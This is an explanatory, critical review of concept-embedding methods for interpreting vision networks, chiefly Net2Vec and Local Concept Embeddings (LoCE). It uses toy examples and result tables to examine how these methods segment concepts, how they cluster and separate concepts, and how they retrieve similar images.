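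Counting only the best channel for each concept can also exaggerate how many concepts share a channel. One channel in AlexNet's first layer was the best match for 25 concepts. Its IoU was 0.25 for "aquarium" and 0.21 for "swimming pool", but less than 0.01 for ten of the others, including "tent" and "balloon", so no channel in that layer matched those ten well.

The scores in the table are not comparable with those of Network Dissection. Channel 15 of conv5 had IoUs of 0.47 for "polka-dotted", 0.42 for "honeycombed" and 0.32 for "chequered", which add up to 1.21. If each IoU were calculated on images of all three textures, it could not exceed the fraction of the channel's active pixels that fall on that texture, and these fractions can't add up to more than 1 if the textures don't overlap. Each score must therefore come from only the images that contain the concept. Activity on honeycombs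 doesn't lower a channel's score for polka dots, so a high score shows that the channel covers the concept well but not that it is specific to it.

### Arithmetic with concept vectors

Since a concept vector is a list of numbers, researchers can add, subtract and compare concepts. The idea comes from language processing, where a program learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Schwalbe recalls the famous example in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" leads to "queen".

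Fong and Vedaldi found similar relations in AlexNet. When they subtracted "green" from the vector for "grass" and added "blue", the nearest concept was "sky". Subtracting "wood" from "tree" gave "plant". The results suggest that the weights for an object include separable contributions from properties such as its colour. The evidence is weak, though, because any vector has a nearest neighbour, which may still be far away, and a few successful sums don't show how often such sums fail.

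Clustering is a broader test because it uses all the vectors. Fong and Vedaldi sorted the 682 vectors from conv5 into 50 clusters. One contained "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" together with "ear", "tail", "muzzle" and "fur". Another contained "mountain", "rock", "cliff" and "badlands". A third contained "blue", "white", "sky" and "cloud", but also "candelabrum" and "ice rink".

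Net2Vec also learned a second set of vectors, for 1,189 concepts, by predicting only whether a concept was present somewhere in an image. It averaged each activation map over all positions, so the surroundings counted as much as the object. The resulting vectors for sheep, cows and horses were close together and separate from those for cats and dogs, which people usually photograph indoors. The vector for birds was near the one for airplanes. In the set learned from masks, the vectors for all the animals were grouped together. Vectors learned from whole images, like those of TCAV, a method from the same period, can evidently encode a concept's typical setting. Masks reduce this effect, but the sofa channel in the toy example shows that they don't remove it.

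Channels in different networks don't correspond, so Net2Vec compares networks by the relations between concepts. Within each network, it measures how far each concept is from every other, then checks whether the pattern of distances is similar in the two networks. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "bridge" in both, the networks are similar in this respect, even if they use quite different channels.

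The same approach works for representations that don't come from images. Fong and Vedaldi selected 501 concepts that had masks and also appeared in two language resources. One was WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories. They represented each concept by marking which of 1,664 WordNet categories lay on its path through the hierarchy. The other was a set of word vectors that they trained on 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Comparing these representations with a vision network's can reveal whether the network groups concepts by category or by something else. In AlexNet, for example, "blue" and "sky" share a cluster, but a hierarchy of categories would put them in different branches.

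### One vector for every image

Net2Vec learns one vector of channel weights for each concept and applies it to every image. This assumes that the same weighted sum separates all instances of the concept from all backgrounds. The assumption can fail even if, for each image, some weighted sum separates the concept from its background.

Suppose the toy layer processes a second photograph, of a cat lying on a smooth leather sofa. The receptive field of the cat's position also includes some of the sofa, so the sofa channel is active there too.

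| Image content | "Fluffy" | "Sofa" | Cat mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| leather sofa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old weights of +1 and −1 give the cat a sum of zero, so it is not detected. Weights of +1 and −0.5 would work for this photograph, but they would mark the fluffy sofa in the first photograph as a cat. No other weights work for both, because the cat's pixel in the second photograph has exactly the same channel activations as the sofa's pixel in the first. A vector trained on both photographs will therefore be wrong on one of them.

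A single vector can also detect a concept while hiding differences within it. If one channel responds to nearby cars and another to distant cars, a vector that gives each a weight of +1 will detect both kinds without showing that the network represents them separately. Mikriukov and colleagues found that training sets of only 50 to 100 images already average out smaller subconcepts, so learning several vectors from random batches of that size would not recover them. They also doubt that a strict boundary between concepts is realistic when the network's representations of, for example, cars and trucks overlap.

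Two of Net2Vec's weakest results may be examples of this problem. "Bottle" and "chair" had low IoUs that fell further when the model used more than one channel. Fong and Vedaldi attributed this to overfitting and to these concepts' images coming from more than one of the collections in Broden. If AlexNet represented all chairs in the same way, mixing collections should matter less. But the collections may also differ in how people drew the outlines, and an average IoU can't distinguish between these two explanations. Learning a separate vector from each image lets researchers compare the images directly.

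## Local concept embeddings: a separate vector for each image

Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate Net2Vec-style vector to each image. This vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), is a list of channel weights that separates the concept from its surroundings in that image. A thousand photographs of cats give a thousand vectors, which researchers can compare, cluster or average. Mikriukov and colleagues first posted the method in November 2023, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it in 2025.

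Random batches of only 10 images would still average out subconcepts. If 10 of 100 car images show distant cars, the chance that such a batch contains at least seven of them is less than one in a million. Even a single image can contain both near and distant cars, and its LoCE blends the two. Using one vector per object would avoid this, but would require a separate outline for every object. The other cars would also have to be removed from the image, or they would count as background.

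### Fitting the vector

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network, an image and the mask of a concept in that image.
2. Run the image through the network and collect the layer's activation maps. For a transformer, put the patch tokens back into a grid first.
3. Rescale the activation maps and the mask to 100 × 100.
4. Set the weight of every channel to zero.
5. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, apply the sigmoid and compare the output with the mask. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat for 50 epochs.
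6. Keep the weights.

An epoch is one pass through the training data, so training on a single image for 50 epochs adjusts the weights only 50 times. The optimiser, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.1, usually changes a weight by no more than about 0.1 per adjustment, so the final weights mostly lie between −5 and 5.

A LoCE is optimised with the Net2Vec loss, applied to a single image. Mikriukov and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign in Fong and Vedaldi's version, and minimising it in that form would reward wrong masks. Net2Vec sets the balancing factor α from the concept's average size across the dataset, whereas a LoCE uses the concept's size in the one image.

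LoCEs also use the activations without Net2Vec's top-0.5% threshold. Weak activations therefore contribute to the mask, which can extend to places where no channel is strongly active. However, the weights become harder to interpret. In Net2Vec, every active channel adds exactly its weight to the sum, whereas in a LoCE, a channel with values around 10 needs only a tenth of the weight of a channel with values around 1 to have the same effect.

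Starting the weights at zero also helps the optimisation. A pixel's effect on the weight updates depends on the slope of the sigmoid, σ(P)(1 − σ(P)), where P is the pixel's weighted sum. With zero weights, every pixel starts at P = 0, where the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. At P = 10, the slope is less than 0.0001. If every weight started at one, the sum over hundreds of channels could be so large that even badly misclassified pixels would have almost no effect.

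Starting the weights at zero also helps when comparing images. If a channel is inactive throughout an image, its weight has no effect on the mask, so training leaves the weight at zero. If the weight started at a random value, it would stay close to that value, and two LoCEs would differ for reasons unrelated to their images.

### The cat, the sofa and the dog

The toy layer now has a third channel, which responds to dogs. The first photograph is again the cat on the fluffy sofa. In the second, a fluffy dog replaces the sofa. The fluffy channel alone would mark the sofa in the first image and the dog in the second, so the first image's LoCE needs a negative weight for the sofa, and the second image's LoCE needs one for the dog.

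In the order fluffy, sofa, dog, the simplest local vectors are (1, −1, 0) for the first photograph and (1, 0, −1) for the second. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 0 + 0\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

The table gives the weighted sum for each kind of content, and sums above zero count as cat.

| Content | Activations | First LoCE (1, −1, 0) | Second LoCE (1, 0, −1) | Mean (1, −0.5, −0.5) | Joint vector (1, −1, −1) |
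|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sofa | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| floor | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each LoCE is correct on its own photograph but wrong on the other. The first would mark the dog as a cat, because it was fitted only to the sofa photograph, where nothing required a negative weight for dogs. The mean of the two vectors is wrong on both photographs, although the vector (1, −1, −1) separates the cat in both. Net2Vec could find that vector because it fits one set of weights to both images at once.

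Mikriukov and colleagues use such means to turn local vectors into more general ones. For a set *Q* of LoCEs from the same layer, the mean is

$$\bar{v}_Q = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v\in Q} v$$

If *Q* contains all the LoCEs of a concept, the mean is the concept's global LoCE (GloCE). If *Q* is a cluster of similar LoCEs, the mean is a sub-global LoCE (SGLoCE). Unlike a single LoCE, both are meant for use on new images.

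The example shows why a GloCE can do worse than a Net2Vec vector. Averaging preserves the weights that all the images share but shrinks those that are useful in only some of them. Real training would probably make the sofa's weight more negative than −1, and a strong enough weight would still exclude the sofa after being halved. But if *n* photographs each show the cat beside a different fluffy thing, and each thing's negative weight is *r* times as strong as the fluffy weight, the mean marks all of these things as cats once *n* exceeds *r*. An SGLoCE has less of this problem if the images in its cluster have similar surroundings. The mean over many sofa photographs would still be (1, −1, 0).

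Mikriukov and colleagues suggest comparing GloCE with Net2Vec to learn how compactly a network represents a concept in one region of its activation space, since the two should perform alike if the concept is compact. However, a gap in performance does not necessarily mean that the concept is spread out. In the example, the cats' activation pixels are identical in the two photographs, yet their LoCEs have a similarity of only 0.5 and the GloCE fails, solely because of what is next to the cat.

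LoCEs capture an object's surroundings partly by design. Mikriukov and colleagues want to know which features distinguish a cat from the particular sofa in the same image, and they use the vectors to find other images with a similar object in a similar setting. But because the surroundings affect the vectors, a difference between two LoCEs is not by itself evidence that the network represents the objects differently.

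### Accuracy on the training image

Mikriukov and colleagues tested LoCEs on six networks released between 2019 and 2021. Four are classifiers and two, YOLOv5 and DETR, are object detectors, which also locate the objects they recognise. The largest test used 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many small and partly hidden objects. The second used 2,147 masks from the simpler PASCAL VOC collection. The third used 165 images of capybaras, which the networks had not been trained on.

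The table gives the mean IoU of the LoCEs. The first and last layers are the first and last of the five to eight tested in each network.

| Network | Type | MS COCO, first layer | MS COCO, best layer | MS COCO, last layer | PASCAL VOC, last layer | Capybaras, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CNN detector | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV3 | CNN classifier | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
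| EfficientNet | CNN classifier | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DETR | transformer detector | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ViT | transformer classifier | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| SWIN | transformer classifier | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Two masks of the same size with an IoU of 0.6 share three quarters of their area. Individual images vary a lot around these means, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 on MS COCO.

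These scores are less impressive than they look, because each one is measured on the same image that supplied the training mask. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit, but whether it can overfit depends on how many weights it has. ViT has 768 channels and only 196 patches. If the activation pixels of those patches are linearly independent, some set of weights reproduces any mask on the grid exactly, even a meaningless scribble. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures for a similar set-up of up to 500 weights per vector and at least 256 positions per image. Ten images therefore supply at least five times as many positions as weights, but a single image may supply only about half as many. Fitting LoCEs to masks of arbitrary shapes would show how much of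 the score depends on the concept, but the tests in the LoCE paper do not include this control.

The capybara results support the same conclusion. The networks had never learned about capybaras, yet this dataset had the highest scores of the three. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to simple scenes and close-up animals. A LoCE needs only some difference between the animal and its surroundings, such as brown fur against green grass, which a network can encode without any concept of a capybara.

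This also helps explain why the scores don't rise steadily with depth. In the classifiers, they fell towards the last layer, where grids are often coarser and the network no longer needs an object's exact position. In DETR, the score dropped from 0.75 to 0.64 at a layer that reduces 2,048 channels to 256. Mikriukov and colleagues think this step erases some of the learned features. Another possible reason is that the fit has fewer weights. The score then rose to 0.68 in the next layer. That layer can't recover information about the image that the reduction destroyed, but it can bring in information from other positions and make the object easier to separate with a weighted sum.

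### Failed fits

A fit counts as a failure if the final mask has an IoU of zero. Mikriukov and colleagues counted failures on 950 MS COCO samples while varying the starting weights and the resolution. The failure rates below are for the settings they chose, starting weights of zero and a resolution of 100 × 100 pixels.

| Network | Lowest rate in any tested layer | Highest rate in any tested layer |
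|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| EfficientNet | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| DETR | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| ViT | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| SWIN | 6.7% | 96.7% |

The 96.7% is from SWIN's first tested layer. SWIN restricts self-attention to small windows and merges them in deeper layers. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, an object in an early layer may be spread over several windows that encode it differently, so no single set of channel weights fits the whole object.

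The optimisation must also cause some of the failures. In SWIN's third tested layer, starting with all weights at zero led to failure on 47.6% of the images and a mean IoU of 0.35. Starting with random weights drawn from a normal distribution reduced the failures to 18.3% and raised the mean IoU to 0.51. The layer's activations were the same in both cases, so the optimisation that started from zero missed better vectors. A low LoCE score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about the concept.

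Resolution matters because a small object can disappear when the mask shrinks, and the fit cannot succeed with no pixels left to find. In DETR's first tested layer, the fit failed on 8.4% of the images at 50 × 50, 0.9% at 100 × 100 and none at 200 × 200. But 200 × 200 needs four times as much computation as 100 × 100. Vanished masks can't explain the failures in SWIN, since the fit failed on only 0.1% of the images in one layer of MobileNetV3 at the same resolution. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues instead shrank the masks to the network's own grid, which saves computation but makes small objects more likely to vanish.

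Some bad fits also don't count as failures. When all weights started at one, YOLOv5's sixth tested layer had no failures, but its mean IoU was 0.16, compared with 0.62 when they started at zero. Many of the masks probably covered most of the image. Such a mask always overlaps the object, so its IoU is never zero.

Some of these problems come from the loss inherited from Net2Vec. It uses the sigmoid's output directly, so a pixel that is confidently wrong hardly affects the weights. Binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, uses the logarithm of the output, so such pixels still affect the weights strongly. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the old loss to make the comparison with Net2Vec fair. Schwalbe and colleagues later switched to a weighted cross-entropy, calling the original less stable.

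### Local vectors against a single vector

Mikriukov and colleagues compared the local vectors and their means with three methods that use one representation for all images: Net2Vec, a version of Net2Vec with 16 channels, and Network Dissection. These are the mean IoUs over all 3,212 MS COCO masks in the last layer used in the comparison.

| Network | LoCE | SGLoCE | GloCE | Net2Vec | Net2Vec, 16 channels | Network Dissection |
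|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

GloCE did worse than Net2Vec in every network, with a gap of 0.06 in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet and 0.34 in SWIN. Dilution, as in the toy example, would produce such gaps, but so would real differences in how the networks represent the objects, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart. The most extreme result came from an earlier SWIN layer, where the GloCE for "person" had an IoU of 0.01 while the SGLoCEs reached 0.51.

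SGLoCEs were comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better in YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, but were behind by 0.05, 0.09 and 0.10 in the last layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN. Mikriukov and colleagues nevertheless describe them as consistently comparable or slightly better. The comparison also favoured SGLoCEs, because it used the best-matching SGLoCE for each image but a single Net2Vec vector for all images of a concept. Someone with a new, unlabelled image would first need a way to choose the right cluster.

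The two weakest methods in the table differ from their original versions. Network Dissection normally marks only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, but here it used the same sigmoid and 0.5 cut-off as the other methods, which marks every position where the channel is above zero. The 16-channel version keeps the 16 most important weights of a Net2Vec vector and sets the rest to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi relearned the weights they kept. Their figure of 16 also came from one layer of AlexNet, and modern networks may need more channels. These results are therefore little evidence of how well a small set of channels could do.

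More general vectors can score higher than LoCEs, although Mikriukov and colleagues treat the LoCE scores as the maximum those vectors could reach. For animals in EfficientNet's last layer, Net2Vec had an IoU of 0.64 and the LoCEs had 0.58. Local fitting could have produced the Net2Vec vector for each of these images, so it must have missed a better solution for some of them. Likely reasons include the short training and the loss, which tends to favour masks that are too large.

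The change with depth is more informative. In the shallowest of ViT's three compared layers, Net2Vec had an IoU of 0.42 and the LoCEs had 0.66, but by the last layer both had 0.52. The gap also shrank in the other five networks, for example from 0.25 to 0.01 in EfficientNet and from 0.30 to 0.05 in DETR. In ViT, about half of the narrowing came from the LoCEs getting worse and the rest from Net2Vec getting better. A single set of weights worked for more of the images in the deeper layer, as we would expect if the network gradually merges different-looking examples into a common representation.

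### Sensitivity to noise

To reveal differences between images, LoCEs should change little when an image changes in ways that hardly matter to a person. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to 950 MS COCO images, kept the masks as they were, and fitted new LoCEs. They measured the correlation between the old and new vectors, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean. A value of 1 means the same pattern of weights, and 0 means no relation.

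They used two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, with a standard deviation of up to 10% of the maximum value. Salt-and-pepper noise turns up to 1% of the pixels black or white. The table gives the range of mean correlations across the two or three layers tested in each network, at the highest level of each kind of noise.

| Network | Gaussian noise, 10% | Salt-and-pepper noise, 1% |
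|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.53–0.72 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.58–0.71 |
| EfficientNet | 0.62–0.69 | 0.59–0.67 |
| DETR | 0.62–0.79 | 0.40–0.60 |
| ViT | 0.79–0.85 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SWIN | 0.47–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that LoCEs are consistently robust even to large amounts of noise, with correlations around or above 0.6. This is fair for weak noise, since Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1% left the correlation at 0.91 or more in every layer except SWIN's last, where it was 0.79. But at the highest level of salt-and-pepper noise, the correlation was below 0.6 in 7 of the 17 layers and fell to 0.40 in one DETR layer.

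The drop may come partly from the networks, whose activations change when the image does, and partly from the fit, because different vectors can produce the same mask. On the sofa photograph, (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, −1) mark the same positions, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.82. The noise test didn't measure whether the new vectors segmented the object as well as the old ones, so it can't show which cause matters more.

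It also lacks a baseline, such as the typical correlation between LoCEs of different cats. A correlation of 0.40 would be reassuring if that baseline were 0.1. If it were 0.5, the result would be worrying, because changing 1% of the pixels in a photograph would alter its vector more than replacing the cat and its whole setting.

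## Comparing the local vectors: subconcepts, confusion, outliers and retrieval

Fitting a LoCE to every image turns a concept into a cloud of points, one for each image. Mikriukov and colleagues compare the points by Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two vectors:

$$\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-v_k)^2}$$

Similar objects in similar surroundings are expected to have nearby LoCEs. A dense group within a concept's cloud of LoCEs may then be a subconcept, an overlap between two clouds is concept confusion, and a point far from the rest of its cloud is an outlier.

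Unlike cosine similarity, Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the toy layer with fluffy, sofa and dog channels, the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (3, −3, 0) mark the same positions as cat, because tripling the weights doesn't change the sign of the weighted sum. But the distance between them is 2.8, twice the distance between (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), two vectors that come from cats in different surroundings. Some of the distance between two LoCEs may therefore reflect how large the weights grew in training.

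### Building and cutting a tree of vectors

Ward clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. At each step it chooses the merger that adds the least to the spread within clusters. For clusters *A* and *B* with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the added spread is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\bar a-\bar b\|_2^2$$

The merges form a tree, with single images as its leaves and the whole collection at its root. Ward clustering produces such a tree even if the vectors have no natural groups, so the researcher has to decide where to cut it.

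When the tree contains several concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues cut it according to purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common concept. If $V_C$ is the set of LoCEs of concept *C*, the purity of a cluster *Q* is

$$\mathrm{ClusterPurity}(Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\max_{C}|Q\cap V_C|$$

Their algorithm starts at the root. It keeps a cluster if its purity is above 0.8 or if it contains fewer than 5% of all vectors. Otherwise it splits the cluster into its two branches and checks each in the same way.

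Suppose a tree of 100 vectors has a cluster of seven buses and three trucks. Its purity is 0.7, so the algorithm splits it. One branch has six buses and one truck, and the algorithm keeps it because its purity is 0.86. The other branch has one bus and two trucks, with a purity of 0.67, but the algorithm keeps it too because three vectors are fewer than 5% of the total.

The purity of a set of clusters is the average of the clusters' purities, weighted by cluster size. For the two branches it is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. The next table gives the mean purity over 50 random samples of images, for the layer with the highest purity in each network.

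| Network | Layer | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN | last | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DETR | second encoder block | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| EfficientNet | last | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| ViT | last | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5 | intermediate | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV3 | last | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Even in SWIN, 39% of the MS COCO vectors were in clusters where another concept was the most common. The purity scores are still far above chance. If the 19 MS COCO concepts were equally common, a single cluster of all the vectors would have a purity of about 0.05.

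Mikriukov and colleagues also treat the large number of clusters as evidence that single vectors are too simple. The algorithm found 17 to 21 clusters on MS COCO, about one per concept. This number hardly varied between layers, although purity ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, so it probably depends more on the 5% limit than on the networks. The algorithm is unsuitable for finding subconcepts because it stops splitting once a cluster is pure, so near and distant cars stay together if they share a branch that contains only cars.

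### Maps in two dimensions

A tree with hundreds of leaves is hard to read, so Mikriukov and colleagues also draw the vectors on a flat map. They use UMAP, a program that links each vector to its nearest neighbours and then arranges all the points in a plane so that linked points stay close. To find groups on the map, they fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the density of points as a sum of *K* bell-shaped components:

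$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $z$ is a position on the map, and each component has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. More components always allow a closer fit, so the team chose *K*, from 1 to 40, by minimising the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln \hat L$$

The first term penalises the number of parameters *m*, where *n* is the number of points, and the second rewards a high likelihood $\hat L$ of the data. In two dimensions, an extra component adds six parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 3 ln *n*, or about 21 for 1,000 points.

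Many concepts needed several components when the team fitted each concept separately. When they fitted all concepts together, some components covered more than one concept. In one DETR layer, for example, bicycles shared a component with motorcycles, and capybaras shared one with bears.

These maps are weaker evidence than the trees. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that reducing hundreds of weights to two coordinates distorts the data. They also say UMAP preserves local density, but UMAP scales the distances around each point by how far away its neighbours are, which removes much of the difference between dense and sparse regions. Distances between separate clusters on the map mean little. A curved or lopsided cloud can need several bell-shaped components even if it has no gaps, so the number of components isn't a count of subconcepts. Fitting the mixture to the original vectors, which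 the team suggests for future work, would avoid the distortion, but curved or lopsided clouds could still need several components.

### Near, middle and distant cars

The main example of subconcepts comes from a tree that contains only cars. Mikriukov and colleagues found separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars in the two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, but only for near and middle-distance cars in the four classifiers. They averaged the vectors in each cluster to get SGLoCEs, and used these to mark cars at the corresponding distance in example images.

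They give two possible reasons for the missing cluster. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where a single object usually dominates the picture, so recognising distant cars was less necessary. The classifiers' deeper layers also have coarse grids, in which a distant car may be smaller than one grid position.

For this analysis, the team chose by hand where to cut each tree. Even if a network's representation of cars changed smoothly with distance, Ward clustering would still produce a tree, and cutting it into three clusters could easily give near, middle and distant cars. The result is therefore good evidence that LoCEs vary with the apparent size of a car, but weak evidence that a network represents three distinct kinds of car. Comparing the gaps between clusters with those in artificial data that varies smoothly would help to distinguish continuous variation from separate kinds.

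It's also unclear whether the differences come from the cars. At the start of a fit, when all the weights are zero, the loss pushes the weight of channel *k* in proportion to

$$\bar A_k^{\,\text{object}}-\bar A_k^{\,\text{surroundings}}$$

the difference between the channel's average activation inside and outside the mask. A change in the surroundings therefore affects the first adjustment as much as an equal change in the object. Near and distant cars usually have different surroundings. A distant car is a small patch in a whole street scene, while a close-up may show only a strip of road beside the car.

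The clusters for people suggest that the setting matters. Mikriukov and colleagues found small clusters of people playing tennis or baseball, skiing and surfing. These could reflect posture or clothing, but also courts, snow and water. Schwalbe and colleagues later found that randomising the backgrounds strongly changed the concept vectors. A simpler check for the car clusters would be to predict each image's cluster from the area of its mask alone. If the predictions were nearly always right, "large" and "small" would be safer names than "near" and "distant", because a car's area in the image also depends on its actual size.

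### Cars, trucks and buses

To measure how far apart two concepts are, Mikriukov and colleagues adapt the Dunn index, a standard measure of how well clusters are separated. The pairwise version divides the smallest distance between LoCEs of different concepts by the largest distance between any two LoCEs in the combined set:

$$\mathrm{Sep}(C_i,C_j)=\frac{\min_{x\in C_i,\;y\in C_j}\|x-y\|_2}{\max_{x,y\in C_i\cup C_j}\|x-y\|_2}$$

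The absolute version compares one concept with all the others. It divides the distance between the concept's closest pair with any other concept by the average distance between two of its own LoCEs:

$$\mathrm{Sep}(C_i)=\frac{\min_{x\in C_i,\;y\notin C_i}\|x-y\|_2}{\mathrm{mean}_{x\neq x'\in C_i}\|x-x'\|_2}$$

These are some of the absolute values, with the range across the six networks.

| Concept | Lowest | Highest |
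|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| car | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| bus | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| cat | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| person | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| capybara | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| zebra | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| bear | 0.53 | 0.73 |

In every network, pairwise separation was also low among cars, trucks and buses, between buses and trains, and between cats and dogs. The mixed vehicle clusters contained vehicles that looked alike but had different labels. The "truck" label covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and some image regions had masks for two different vehicle classes.

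Such double labels are a serious problem for the separation index because it depends on the single closest pair. Suppose the LoCEs lie on a line, with buses at 0, 1 and 2 and trucks at 10, 11 and 12. The pairwise separation is 8/12, or 0.67. If someone has also labelled a bus as a truck, which adds a truck LoCE at 2.1, the separation falls to 0.1/12, or less than 0.01, even though the other points have not moved.

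The index also tends to fall as the number of images grows, since more images create more chances for a close pair. As an alternative, Mikriukov and colleagues use the overlap ratio, which measures how far one concept intrudes into another's region. It is the fraction of a concept's LoCEs whose nearest neighbour in the other concept is closer than their nearest neighbour in their own:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}(C_i,C_j)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\left|\left\{x\in C_i:\min_{y\in C_j}\|x-y\|_2<\min_{z\in C_i,\,z\neq x}\|x-z\|_2\right\}\right|$$

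One bad label has little effect here because every LoCE in the concept counts equally. The measure is asymmetric, so it can show that cars intrude on trucks more than trucks do on cars. The team found this pattern and think it is probably because cars have more images than any other concept except people. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation, because people remained well separated. The overlap of road vehicles is credible because the separation index, the overlap ratio and the mixed clusters all indicate it.

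Other overlaps seem to come from the setting. The LoCEs for boats were close to those for elephants in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3, which the team attributes to watery scenes. A network could tell boats from elephants perfectly and still produce similar LoCEs for them if, in both cases, the main task is separating a large object from water. The team suggests that confusion in the vectors might lead to detection errors, but did not check this against the networks' actual mistakes.

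The networks were not trained on capybaras, yet the capybara LoCEs were mostly close to those of other animals and sometimes mixed with those of bears, most of which have brown fur in MS COCO. Mikriukov and colleagues see this grouping as a sign that the representations are meaningful, and it does suggest that the networks' general features for fur and animal shapes carry over to a new species. But capybaras also had the second-highest absolute separation of the 20 concepts in EfficientNet, at 0.74, so high separation is not evidence that a network has learned a concept. The simple, close-up scenes in the capybara collection may be enough to set these LoCEs apart.

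### Finding similar images

LoCEs can also serve as a search index. The user chooses an image and a mask, and the program returns the images whose LoCEs are closest to the query's. A search with a person on a surfboard returned other surfing and water scenes, and one with a cat beside a monitor returned cats near screens. A capybara with a person in the background returned more capybaras with people. But a search with baseball players also returned skiers, in quite different settings.

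To score the results, Mikriukov and colleagues used each of the 3,212 MS COCO LoCEs as a query and counted a result as relevant if it had the same concept label. For a single query *q*, the average precision over the first *k* results is

$$\mathrm{AP}_k(q)=\frac{1}{r_q}\sum_{i\in H_q}\mathrm{prec}_q(i)$$

Here $H_q$ is the set of positions, from 1 to *k*, that hold a relevant result, $\mathrm{prec}_q(i)$ is the fraction of the first *i* results that are relevant, and $r_q$ is the number of relevant items. The final score, mAP@*k*, is the mean over all queries. Suppose a search for a cat returns cat, dog, cat, cat, dog. The cats are at positions 1, 3 and 4, where the precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing the sum by 3 gives 0.81, although only 60% of the results are cats.

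In the example, $r_q$ is the number of relevant items among the results, so a search with one correct result followed by four wrong ones gets a perfect score. If $r_q$ were instead the number of relevant images in the whole collection, a perfect search for one of the 500 people could score only 5/499 at *k* = 5, far below the reported values. Setting $r_q$ to *k* would avoid both problems, but it is unclear from the published definition which version the team used. The mAP@5 scores for each network's best layer were as follows.

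| Network | People | Vehicles | Animals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| SWIN | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| ViT | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

At *k* = 1 the score is unambiguous because it is the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the same label. Mikriukov and colleagues report that more than 20% of these nearest neighbours belonged to a different class. The person class may score highest partly because it has the most images, so a query for a person has more possible matches nearby.

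None of these scores measures whether the settings match, since a surfer and a skier both count as "person". The evidence that the search finds matching settings comes from looking at examples. Measuring this would require labels for the scenes as well as the objects.

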